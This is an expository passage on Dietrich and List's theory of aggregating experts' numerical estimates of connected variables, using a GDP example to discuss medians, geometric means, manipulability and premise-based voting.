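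For a single variable, the median also has the smallest total distance from the estimates, which is how the median rule for judgments got its name. When several variables are connected, taking the median of each one separately can give an inconsistent result. In the following example, GDP must equal productivity times employment.

| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
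| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

The medians of the first two columns imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, and the averages imply 3,090 billion. Neither matches the figure in the last column.

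Dietrich and List prove that no rule meets six conditions if the variables have a connection that involves at least three of them at once. This means that some combination of values for three or more variables is impossible, but becomes possible when any one of the values is left open. The medians in the table are such a combination. Collective rationality, anonymity and independence for each variable are familiar from judgments. The other three conditions are these:

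- **Universality:** the rule accepts every profile of consistent estimates.
- **Pairwise neutrality:** suppose everyone submits one of two sets of estimates, and the first wins when exactly the members of C submit it. Then the second wins when exactly the members of C submit that one.
- **Reinforcement monotonicity:** if someone switches to the group's estimates, the outcome stays the same.

The theorem does not assume unanimity, and it applies whenever one variable is a genuine function of two or more others. Earlier theorems on many-valued issues required much more structure. Taking the median of each variable violates only collective rationality. Choosing the set of estimates with the smallest total distance from the others violates only independence, and so does choosing the most common set, if a suitable method breaks ties.

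Dietrich and List consider independence and reinforcement monotonicity contestable, and the other four conditions hard to drop. They question why independence should make a group ignore its members' views on productivity and employment when it estimates GDP. They also question why reinforcement monotonicity should rule out averaging just because the average changes when one person adopts it as their own estimate.

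In the GDP example, if the panel multiplies the three estimates in each column and takes the cube root, it gets about 102,300 euros per worker, 29.4 million workers and a GDP of 3,004 billion euros. Before rounding, these figures fit together exactly, because the cube root of a product is the product of the cube roots. For positive quantities linked by multiplication, this *geometric mean* satisfies every condition except reinforcement monotonicity. The ordinary average does the same when the constraint is a sum, as in the budget example.

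Their answer to both questions is manipulation. An expert who thinks the others' estimates are too low can raise an average or a geometric mean by exaggerating. Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if someone can move the group's value for some variable towards their own by misreporting. They prove that any non-manipulable rule that accepts all profiles of consistent estimates satisfies independence and reinforcement monotonicity. So no non-manipulable rule can meet the other four conditions when three or more variables are connected in this way.

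The exact conditions for non-manipulability are slightly stronger. Besides independence, the group's value must not change when someone's estimate moves closer to it. If a person who agrees with the group changes their estimate, the group's value must not move further in that direction than the person does. Taking the median of each variable meets these conditions. Dietrich and List add that not everyone who can manipulate will do so, since people may value honesty or know too little about the other estimates.

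They also ask when the median is correct. Suppose that people's estimates are independent given the facts, that everyone is equally good at estimating, and that each person has a better than even chance of not overestimating a variable, and likewise of not underestimating it. The median then becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its chance of being exactly right approaches certainty. Since the true values are consistent with one another, inconsistencies also become rarer. Both chances can exceed one half only if each person has some chance of being exactly right, which is plausible for a weight in whole pounds but much less so for GDP to the nearest euro.

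Dietrich and List consider the other assumptions very unrealistic, because people share evidence that can mislead them all. They therefore assume only that people are competent more often than not, and independent once all common influences are taken into account. Larger groups are still more accurate, but even a very large group can be wrong when the situation is misleading.

The inconsistency remains, and they offer two remedies. One is to use the median only when people's estimates are *comonotonic*, meaning that of any two people, one has estimates at least as high as the other's on every variable. In an odd group, the medians are then all one person's estimates and so are consistent, as with judgments that line up from left to right. The three experts do not meet this condition, because Expert 2 has the lowest estimate of productivity but the highest of employment.

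The other remedy is premise-based voting, with medians for the premises. If productivity and employment are the premises, GDP is 2,756 billion, and all three figures match Expert 3's estimates. The panel could instead treat employment and GDP as the premises, which gives a productivity of about 111,500 euros, or productivity and GDP, which gives about 27.4 million workers. Dietrich and List think the method works well when it is clear which variables depend on which, but doubt that this is always clear for systems such as the economy or the climate.
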